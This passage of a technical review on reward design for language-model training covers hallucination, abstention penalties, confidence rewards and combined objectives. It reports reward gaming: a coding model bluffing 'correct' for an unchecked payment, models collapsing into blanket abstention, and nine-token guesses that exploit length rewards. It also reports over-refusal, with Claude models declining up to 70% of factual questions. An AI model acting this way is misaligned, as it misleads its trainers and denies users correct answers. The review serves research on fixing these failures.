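| SimpleQA | Yao and colleagues | 23.8% | 28.5% | not tested | not tested |
| TriviaQA | Yao and colleagues | 76.8% | 79.0% | not tested | not tested |
| TruthfulQA | Li and Ng | 53.0% | 45.2% | 59.0% | 62.4% |
| HaluEval-QA | Li and Ng | 70.6% | 51.8% | 62.6% | 70.2% |
| HalluQA | Li and Ng | 59.1% | 51.1% | 53.1% | 56.0% |

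R1 is better than V3 at recalling facts but worse on the tests that Li and Ng chose, such as TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Whether R1 counts as an example of the problem therefore depends on the test. Li and Ng's own table also includes a counterexample, OpenAI's o1, which did better on all three of their tests than GPT-4o, a model that doesn't reason at length.

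Some HaluEval-QA scores are also too low for missing knowledge to explain. The model chooses which of two candidate answers is correct, so random guessing would score about 50%, but QwQ-32B scored 29.6% and a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 scored 11.6%. The models may have answered in a format the grading missed, reached the output limit before answering, or systematically picked the false candidate.

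Li and Ng also give three theoretical reasons why a 0-or-1 reward would cause hallucination: rare successes make the updates noisy, the model has to keep its outputs varied to find correct answers, and a model that is certain of a wrong answer gets no signal to change. The last point holds for GRPO, where a group of identical wrong answers has zero advantage, but it explains why errors survive training, but not why they become more common. The point about variety doesn't match the usual course of training, in which responses grow more alike.

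According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (January 2026), researchers were still debating whether models trained with both stages hallucinate more.

### What training runs show

*AbstentionBench* (2025) evaluates checkpoints of the open model Tülu from each stage of its training. The share of unanswerable questions on which the model correctly abstained fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Something other than the reward may have caused the fall, since this is only a comparison of checkpoints.

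Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) come closer to a causal test in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. They trained six open models with GRPO on factual questions and rewarded only the final answer. In their example, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" but writes along the way that Everest is in Arizona. GRPO reinforces the whole rollout, including the false statement.

To measure the effect, they took a correct rollout for each training question and had GPT-4.1-mini find a false statement in its reasoning. They turned that statement into one of four options in a multiple-choice question and measured how often the model picked the false option before and after the update. They did the same for false statements about questions outside the training set.

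Models picked the reinforced falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often after the update, compared with 0.17 points for other falsehoods. The effect was about as strong when the model had corrected itself later in the trace. It was strongest on hard questions, where a rare correct rollout has a large advantage. When "None of the above" was the right choice, models chose it 7.23 points less often after a falsehood had been reinforced. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 reduced the memorization by only about half a point.

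This is good evidence that rewarding a correct answer also teaches the false statements that come with it. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, because the comparison questions were never part of the training. False statements from failed rollouts on the same training questions would make a better control. Atmakuru and Goyal also caution that picking a false statement from a list is not the same as writing it unprompted, though the probability of that rose too. The models' accuracy on test questions improved over the same training.

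Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, found a clear benefit from a similar reward. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without a reasoning trace. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, OLMo's from 22.8% to 36.9% and Qwen's from 21.4% to 34.1%. None of the test questions asked for a fact from the training set. Before this training, the models could usually produce the same answers if sampled 256 times, so training mostly brought out facts they already had. None of the models improved on SimpleQA, where they started at 4% to 5%.

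Yang and colleagues didn't measure abstention, so the higher accuracy they found could have come from the model guessing at questions it used to decline, which would also produce more wrong answers. Even so, their result makes it hard to blame outcome-only rewards in general for a loss of factual accuracy. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, the models that lost the most had trained on formal problems such as mathematics, so the subject of the training questions may matter as much as the form of the reward.

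The two studies also show a trade-off in choosing training questions. Yang and colleagues found that the hardest questions, whose answers never appeared in 128 samples before training, made up about 18% of the data but could provide about 83% of the gain on their own. In Atmakuru and Goyal's study, training on the hardest questions taught models the most falsehoods. Dropping these questions would avoid some of the damage but probably lose most of the benefit. Yang and colleagues trained without a reasoning trace, which at least leaves no false reasoning to reinforce.

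Li and Ng added a reward for reasoning sentences that agree with a reference text, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval-QA, the same method did better than plain GRPO trained on the same questions. Rewarding factual reasoning therefore helps, but the comparison with plain GRPO can't show that plain GRPO made the model less truthful than it was before training.

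*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) proposes an experiment that is still missing, a randomised comparison of rewards in which every run starts from the same base checkpoint. Measuring right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately in that experiment would show how much of the change comes from the reward.

### Rival explanations

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse than the larger models because smaller models know less about the world. This fits the result that 57% of its PersonQA answers were wrong. But o4-mini left more questions unanswered than o3 did, so small size doesn't seem to make a model more willing to answer. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of o1 and o3, so it is unknown whether size contributes to the difference between them.

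Tu and colleagues' tests showed that imitating long reasoning traces can be enough to make a model abstain less often. But the models they tested had imitated R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so the tests don't settle whether reinforcement learning is the original cause.

A model that makes more claims per answer has more chances to be wrong. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with five claims contains an error 23% of the time, and one with 15 claims 54% of the time. This matters for tests that count a whole answer as false if any detail is wrong, such as the biography test in OpenAI's joint evaluation with Anthropic (OpenAI, 2025). Reporting errors per claim as well as per answer helps show whether a model has more wrong answers because its claims are less accurate or because it makes more of them.

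Reasoning for longer before answering is a less likely cause. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms and entities that don't exist. Reasoning models invented answers about them more often than other models did, but a larger reasoning budget didn't increase how often they did so. GPT-OSS-20B invented fewer answers at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one, though some of its longer traces hit the token limit before reaching an answer, which may have hidden further inventions.

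*PhantomBench* also found that reasoning models were more likely to abstain when asked whether something exists, but did much worse when asked for its meaning, date or place. The wording of a question can evidently lead a model to describe something even if it would have abstained when asked whether that thing exists.

Finally, OpenAI suggests that its models may do badly on these tests because it trained them to expect a browsing tool, which is unavailable in the tests. The same questions were almost trivial for current models with browsing switched on. The o3 figures therefore imply less about everyday use with search, but the problem remains for developers who run the model without search and for users whose questions have no answer online.

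### Current rates

OpenAI now lists o3 and o4-mini as no longer in production. In August 2025, it described their successor, GPT-5, as significantly less likely to hallucinate, but the announcement of the joint evaluation results included no figures for GPT-5.

*HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial worlds whose true state the testers know. Across its grid-world probes, the hallucination rate was 4.8% to 5.0% for GPT-5.5 and 7.2% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the reasoning budget. More reasoning made little difference overall, but on questions about causes, Claude's rate rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at the highest budget. Both models stayed below 1.5% on the uncertainty probes.

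These rates can't be compared with PersonQA's to tell whether the problem has shrunk since o3, because questions about an artificial world don't test memory for facts about real people. Both developers have since released newer models, so a trainer or buyer who needs a current rate should test the exact model, with and without search, and count abstentions separately.

### The cost of declining too often

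A model can have a hallucination rate of zero if it never answers. In the joint evaluation, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. On OpenAI's factual tests, without browsing, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined as many as 70% of the questions. On a test about real people, the Claude models had extremely low hallucination rates. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as they did, but also more false ones. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, had the best overall result on that test.

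The Claude models show that other parts of training can outweigh the incentive to guess. But because they decline so often, they also give fewer correct answers. Opus 4, for instance, declined to write a short biography of the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, which o3 wrote. Sonnet 4 declined to name the building where a well-known YouTuber had married, but it did so because it treated the question as a matter of privacy, not because it admitted to not knowing the answer.

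On SimpleQA, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 49 right, while another declines 70 and gets 15 of the remaining 30 right. The second model gives 36 fewer wrong answers and 34 fewer right ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as it might for a doctor checking a dose, the second model is the better choice. Someone looking for leads to verify might prefer the first.

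A model that declines mostly the questions it would get wrong should normally be more accurate on the rest. The similar ratios therefore mean either that the Claude models often declined questions they could have answered, or that they knew less than o3 and offset this by declining more. Their refusals were at least partly well targeted, since both models declined about a third of history questions, but Opus 4 declined 62% and Sonnet 4 81% of music questions, which nearly all the models found hardest.

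*DeclineCraft* (2026) measures the same drawback in models that can look at retrieved documents. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain raised the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined from 35.7% to 89.3%. But the fine-tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the 395 answerable questions that the fine-tuned model declined.

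## Training a model to admit what it does not know

An outcome-only reward gives credit for a lucky guess but never for "I don't know", so training a model to abstain requires changing either the training questions or the reward. Of the two, changing the questions is simpler.

### Adding questions that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often models refused unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning, then tried to repair the loss. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with a reward of 1 or 0. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions on all three tests. On UMWP, a set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of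 the unanswerable questions before training and 8% afterwards.

Another test, SelfAware, consists of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Refusals fell there too, so a habit of always answering can carry over from mathematics to other subjects. The incentive explanation of o3's hallucinations depends on the habit carrying over in this way.

The repair used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. One problem describes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, gives the average after someone erases one, and asks which number is missing. In the original, the numbers start at 1. Without that fact the problem has more than one solution, but a model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and judged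 87% of them to be properly unanswerable. Training on the others may sometimes have rewarded the model for refusing a problem it could have solved.

The reward stayed at 1 or 0:

- on an answerable problem, 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal
- on an unanswerable problem, 1 for a refusal and 0 for any answer

The table compares ordinary training with training in which unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the data.

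| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, MATH-500 | Accuracy, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.40 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

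The largest losses were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so a drop of 8 points is about three problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model lost 10 points there although it had barely learned to refuse, so refusals can't explain its loss. That loss and some of the others on AMC23 may be noise.

That small model needed more unanswerable problems in its training data. Its average refusal rate stayed near 15% when these problems made up 10% of the data, but reached about 90% when they made up 30%. This is probably because the model almost never produced a refusal for training to reinforce. However, larger shares can reduce accuracy on solvable problems. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on them fell from about 0.55 to 0.45.

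The results support the claim that the models learned to identify unanswerable questions, which is narrower than Shi and colleagues' conclusion that they learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. A refusal on an answerable problem still earns 0, so a model that can't solve the problem still gains by guessing. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would get a perfect score on SelfAware.

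### Charging for wrong answers

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports that leading models still gave many wrong answers when the prompt allowed them to abstain and warned of severe penalties for errors. The paper puts the penalty in the training reward instead of the prompt, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer.

If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

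p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero, the payment for abstaining, when

p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues proposed the same rule for benchmarks, and it goes back to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to decide. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, models trained on logic puzzles with higher penalties made fewer errors and were right more often when they answered.

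The penalty also lets GRPO learn when every guess is wrong. Suppose again that 8 of 16 rollouts guess and 8 abstain. If all the guesses are wrong, a penalty of 1 gives each abstention an advantage of +1 and each guess −1. If exactly one guess is right, the correct guess gets +2.3, each wrong guess −1.0 and each abstention +0.6. The advantages then total −5 for the guesses and +5 for the abstentions, whereas under the 1-or-0 reward the total for the guesses was positive.

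Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared a three-valued reward (1, 0 and −1) with a two-valued one that pays −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages when the models had no retrieved documents to consult, with the unanswered share calculated from the other two:

| Model | Reward | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
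|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | two-valued | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | two-valued | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

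The two kinds of run differed only in the reward, so the comparison is close to the missing experiment on hallucination. Rewarding only correct answers nearly eliminated abstention in both models and raised the share of wrong answers by 9 to 10 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the reward can cause this degradation, at least when the training questions are factual.

Models trained with the three-valued reward gave fewer wrong answers than those trained with the two-valued reward, but also fewer right ones. Per 100 questions, Llama gave about 43 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones, while Qwen gave 58 fewer wrong and 10 fewer right. This is a much better tradeoff than that of the cautious Claude models in OpenAI's joint evaluation with Anthropic. When Llama could consult documents, its accuracy was 37.7% before training, 52.2% after training with the two-valued reward and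 44.4% after training with the three-valued one.

In one comparison, supervised fine-tuning made a model abstain too often. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and taught the model to say "I don't know" when none was correct. It then abstained on 91.3% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K and solved only 2.4%. The model trained with the three-valued reward solved 84.6%, up from 83.0% before training.

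Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of −0.5 or +0.5 for abstaining, instead of 0. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and abstaining earns *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above (1 + *a*)/2.

| Payment for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
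| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what that reward maximises. If each abstention also counted for half a point, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. A trainer should choose the reward for abstaining based on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

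The penalty can also vary by question. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about images and penalized errors more heavily if people tend to miss them. Accuracy on the questions with hard-to-spot errors was 6 to 10 points higher than with a reward for correctness alone.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of abstaining, a model can give its best answer and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward the answer and the stated confidence together:

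reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. The reward is 0.99 for a right answer at 90% confidence, −0.81 for a wrong answer at 90%, and −0.01 for a wrong answer at 10%.

One might worry that a model would give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, since those get a perfect Brier score. The expected reward shows why this doesn't pay. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

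p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p. That maximum is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every scoring rule has this property. A logarithmic score also encourages honest probabilities, but an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a 0.69 penalty, or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would gain by being wrong on purpose whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%.

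Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on mathematics and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. They removed one or both of the needed documents from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
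| HotpotQA | correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | with confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The correctness-only reward improved calibration on the training subject, probably because the model stayed confident while its accuracy rose, but made it worse on other subjects. Adding the confidence term improved calibration everywhere, with almost no loss of accuracy on the training subject, though the error on other subjects was still large, at 0.21 to 0.25.

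Confidence figures can have low calibration error without being very informative. A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but a user can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, the HotpotQA model gave the right one higher confidence 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's confidence is useful but far from reliable. On mathematics the figure was 67%, while a second model trained only to predict whether answers were right reached 78%.

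The other drawback is that responses are longer, because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. This raised the average response on HotpotQA from 92 tokens to 249. Without the analysis, responses averaged 113 tokens and the calibration error was 0.09, which may be low enough for many uses.

This reward doesn't teach the model to abstain, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right still earns slightly more than zero on average (0.0025) if the model reports that 5% confidence. A developer therefore has to choose the confidence level below which answers are withheld.

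### Rewarding steps that the evidence supports

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most elaborate of these repairs, also looks at the reasoning. It uses questions that come with documents and a list of which ones are needed to answer them. Removing a needed document makes a question unanswerable.

FaithRL sets its payments from the model's own record. If the model is correct on a share x of questions before training and hallucinates on a share y, then

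- a correct response earns y
- a refusal of an answerable question earns 0
- a hallucination earns −x

Refusing an unanswerable question counts as correct. When a question has an answer, attempting it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above x/(x + y). On the training data's test set, Llama started with x = 54.1% and y = 32.8%, which gives a threshold of 62%. Qwen's threshold was 78%. The threshold is therefore higher for a model that makes fewer errors at the start.

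A second model also checks whether each reasoning step uses only the needed evidence. Training then reinforces only the supported steps in rollouts that score above their group's average, and discourages only the unsupported steps in the rest. This should help avoid reinforcing false statements in correct rollouts, since Atmakuru and Goyal found that models memorise such statements.

The table gives averages over three test sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions.

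| Training | Llama, correct | Llama, hallucinated | Qwen, correct | Qwen, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 30.4% | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 80.7% | 16.1% | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| *TruthRL* | 81.2% | 13.1% | 82.2% | 9.3% |
| Confidence reward, with a cutoff | 56.8% | 39.1% | 61.3% | 28.5% |
| *FaithRL* | 84.3% | 9.8% | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Plain GRPO already halved Llama's hallucinations, because the training data included unanswerable questions. This simplest repair provided about two-thirds of the total improvement for Llama but only a fifth for Qwen.

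Both parts of FaithRL seem necessary. On Qwen, the new rewards alone lowered correctness from 82.8% to 79.8%, and the step checks alone lowered it to 77.8%. Together they nearly restored correctness and produced fewer hallucinations than either did alone.

The confidence reward did worse here than no training, which conflicts with Damani and colleagues' results. The paper tested it as a rival to its own method and may have tuned it less, so the score deserves some caution. The cutoff for withholding answers may also have been poorly suited to these questions.

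The share of steps that the evidence supports rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, but the same checker supplied the training signal and measured this share. Accuracy on GSM8K is better evidence because GSM8K was not part of the training, and it was 14.6 points higher with FaithRL than with plain GRPO. FaithRL used 13.7% more GPU time. The data would be a larger burden for most developers, since every training question needs a list of the evidence required to answer it, as Gui and colleagues acknowledge.

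### When the safe answer takes over

Any reward function that gives a fixed score for one kind of answer makes that answer a safe option, and a model can learn to choose it every time. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when this happens.

In the coding task, a model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails. A program checks that input, and the answer earns r if the function does fail on it and 0 otherwise. The answer "correct" is never checked and always earns b, so the model can earn b by bluffing when the function has a bug.

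If the model's bug reports succeed at a rate p, an honest attempt earns pr on average and the bluff earns b. Honesty should therefore survive training when

pr / b > 1

For a 3-billion-parameter coding model with p = 0.735, r must be more than 1/0.735, or about 1.36, times b.

A penalty for wrong answers leads to the same rule. Suppose a right answer is rewarded with 1, abstaining with 0, and a wrong answer with −c. Adding c to each reward gives 1 + c, c and 0 without changing how the options compare. The model should keep answering when c is below p/(1 − p), where p is now its accuracy when it answers. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model that answered 70.1% of school arithmetic problems correctly, this limit is 2.34. With penalties below the limit, the trained model abstained on 1% to 3% of test problems. With a penalty four times as high, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem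 it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

At that penalty, a model should still answer whenever it is more than 90% sure. The collapse shows that a penalty can change a model's behavior on every problem at once, because learning to say "I don't know" on one problem makes it more likely on all of them. Wei and colleagues' models were more selective. On CRAG without documents, Qwen still answered about a third of the questions after training, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 39% to 74%. Their penalty was much milder, and models may also be better at telling which facts they know than at predicting their own arithmetic mistakes.

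Across seven model-task combinations, no run above the threshold of 1 collapsed. Some runs slightly below it also survived, because p rose during training. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's starting success rate. The two gave the same average reward at first, but the lottery's reward did not increase as the model improved. They ran nine matched pairs below the threshold on a task of deciding whether a statement follows from given rules. Five of the nine runs with the checker survived, while all nine with the lottery collapsed.

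On the easier version of this task, a simple classifier fitted to the models' internal activations before training could still tell true statements from false ones after the models had collapsed. The models still represented the distinction internally even though their answers no longer reflected it, so changing the reward might be enough to restore it in their answers.

These experiments used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. That division can cancel the effect of a carefully chosen penalty. If 15 of 16 rollouts abstain and one answers, standard GRPO gives the answer an advantage of +3.9 if it is right and −3.9 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The confidence threshold for answering then moves to 50%, as Che and colleagues showed in work that Bottman and Oblomkov cite. Pang and colleagues also left out the division because it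 would have cancelled their heavier penalties.

### The early dip, the ceiling and when to cut the payment

Before training, the coding model called 66% of buggy programs buggy and 80% of correct programs correct. The table shows the results of training at four reward levels.

| pr/b | r/b | Buggy called buggy, step 10 | Step 40 | Step 100 | Correct called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
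| 0.95 | 1.29 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 1.70 | 26% | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 2.72 | 51% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 4.08 | 87% | 99% | 93% | 45% |

At 1.25, honesty fell to zero and then began to recover. The dip comes from the correct programs in the training data. The model quickly learns to answer "correct" on those, where it is the right answer, and the habit spills over to the buggy ones. At any given step, honesty rises only when

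pr / b > 1 + κ

where κ (kappa) measures the pull from the correct programs. For both coding models in the study, the right-hand side starts at about 2.1. As the model settles on the correct programs, κ shrinks towards zero and the original threshold of 1 takes over. A trainer who stopped the second run at step 40 would wrongly conclude that the payment could never work.

Removing the correct programs from training did eliminate the dip, but within 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy.

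Rewarding bug reports too heavily has a similar effect. When pr/b exceeds about 2.2, the push towards "buggy" outweighs what the model learns from the correct programs. With pr/b at 3, the coding model labelled only 45% of correct programs as correct after 100 steps, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini only 52%. For the coding model, then, r should be between about 1.4 and 2.9 times b, preferably towards the upper end to limit the dip.

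Both ends of that range are approximate. Each reward level was run once per coding model, and the experiments show only that the lower threshold lies between pr/b values of 0.95 and 2. Even the best setting raised the coding model's overall accuracy only modestly, from 73% to about 77% with equal numbers of buggy and correct programs.

Since a model's success rate p rises while it trains against a real checker, Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward r and lowering it later. The trainer remeasures p during training and lowers r when the new p is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 after the cut. For example, if the coding model's success rate rose from 0.735 to 0.80, the lowest safe r would fall from 1.36 to 1.25 times b.

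They tested this schedule only on the logical deduction task. On the harder version of the task, they first trained a model by rewarding only checked answers, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a reward that was too low for the original model (pr/b was 0.92 at its old success rate). In three runs, honesty never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%. In three other runs that used the low reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20% to 47%.

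If a program can check both answers, a trainer can avoid the problem by rewarding only answers that pass the check. On the deduction task, models trained this way stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout.

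## Combining repairs without creating new losses

Most published repairs protect one quality, but users want several at once. A coding assistant should write programs that work, are secure and are easy to change. It should also explain them in the user's language. Protecting one quality can damage another. DeepSeek's language reward slightly lowered coding scores, and when Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on well-typed code, fewer of its programs worked.

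### Five kinds of repair

| Repair | Suits a case where | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add a reward term | a program or judge can score the quality cheaply | the model may earn the new term instead of doing the task |
| Require a minimum standard before paying | one quality clearly matters most | no signal on problems where the model never meets the standard |
| Change the training data | the problems or tests cause the loss | good problems and tests take work to build |
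| Fine-tune afterwards | good examples exist | the model can lose skills that the examples don't exercise |
| Constrain the output at use | the rule is simple, or nobody can retrain the model | the model itself gets no better |

If the data are at fault, changing them should usually come first. An extra reward term can't make up for a test with a wrong expected output, and a model that never sees an unanswerable question gets no practice at declining to answer one.

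Yao and colleagues compared several of the other options on the same security tasks. These are their results for the 7-billion-parameter model on SafeSQL, the set of database problems:

| Repair | Works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions to similar tasks | 81.2% | 89.4% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning on secure code from elsewhere (SafeCoder) | 47.1% | 89.4% | 43.5% |
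| Constraining the output (CodeGuard+) | 63.5% | 88.2% | 56.5% |
| Rewriting the prompt (PromSec) | 9.4% | 85.9% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with tests and a detector | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Fine-tuning helped when the examples resembled the task. Fine-tuning on secure code from elsewhere hardly changed security, and far fewer programs worked. Reinforcement learning did best here, though the detector that supplied its reward also graded the results. Fine-tuning can work better for a weak model. On the other security set, 45.7% of the smallest model's programs were both working and secure after fine-tuning, against 39.6% after reinforcement learning.

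### Adding and multiplying scores

A trainer who rewards two qualities has to combine two scores into one number. The table gives three ways to do this for a program that scores 1 or 0 for working and 1 or 0 for being secure.

| Program | Average | Product | Security counts only if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Works but is insecure | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Secure but useless | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
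| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding equally weighted scores for functionality and security gives a secure program that does nothing the same reward as a working program with a security hole. Multiplying the scores gives both programs zero reward, so the model can't make up for failing at one quality by succeeding at the other.

Multiplying the two rewards weakens the signal early in training. Suppose a new model's programs work 10% of the time and are secure 20% of the time, independently, so 2% are both. A group of 16 rollouts then contains at least one program that is both only 28% of the time. In the other 72% of groups, every product is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Adding the rewards gives a signal in 99% of groups, but over two-thirds of the programs that earn 0.5 are secure programs that don't work. Counting security only for working programs, often called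 gating, gives a signal in 81% of groups and never rewards a program that doesn't work.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared these rules in training. One experiment rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for answering mathematics problems correctly and for keeping responses under 200 tokens.

| Reward | Solved within four attempts | Average length (tokens) | Correct and short |
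|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum, 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Both required | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

When the rewards for correctness and length were added together, the model stopped reasoning and wrote a bare guess of about nine tokens. This is expected with equal weights, because a short guess gets 0.5 for certain, while a full solution that runs over the length limit gets 0.5 only if it is right. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward unless the model is always right.

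Weighting correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 should help, because a full solution then has a higher expected reward than a short response whenever its chance of being correct is above about 11%. But when every rollout on a problem is wrong, short responses still get 0.1 and long ones get 0, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes that difference count as much as one between 1 and 0. The division can't be the only cause of collapse, since training with equal weights also collapsed without it.

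Rewarding only solutions that were both correct and short, which is the same as multiplying the two scores when each is 1 or 0, also failed. The final model's solutions were correct and short 20.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% in the gated run. Long correct solutions received no reward under this rule, so training probably did not reinforce the reasoning the model needed to write short correct ones. Gating preserved that reasoning, but the share of problems solved was about five percentage points lower than with a reward for correctness alone.

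Adding scores together doesn't always fail. Yao and colleagues averaged their two scores and lost almost no correctness. Secure code usually isn't much harder to get working than insecure code, whereas a 200-token limit rules out most full solutions. Robeyns and Aitchison used weights that let a tidy program that failed its tests outscore a correct one, and correctness fell in one of their three models.

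*H²R* (2026) also compares gates on the credit given for reasoning. It reports 45.65% accuracy when only correct answers earn that credit, 41.30% with a softer gate and 39.13% with no gate. These are all multiples of 1/46, which suggests that the test had 46 problems and that the best and worst results differ by only three, so the comparison is weak evidence that gating improves accuracy. The clearer result is that 34.2% of wrong responses earned high marks for reasoning when there was no gate.

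Gating can also cause problems early in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, reports that rewarding behavior only when the model's output was correct stopped the model from gaming those rewards. It warns that gated rewards can't shape behavior on tasks the model almost never gets right, and suggests fine-tuning first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems. If there are no tests to use as a gate, a trainer can use a rougher standard. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) compares each program with one the model wrote before this training, and penalizes secure programs that are suspiciously short.

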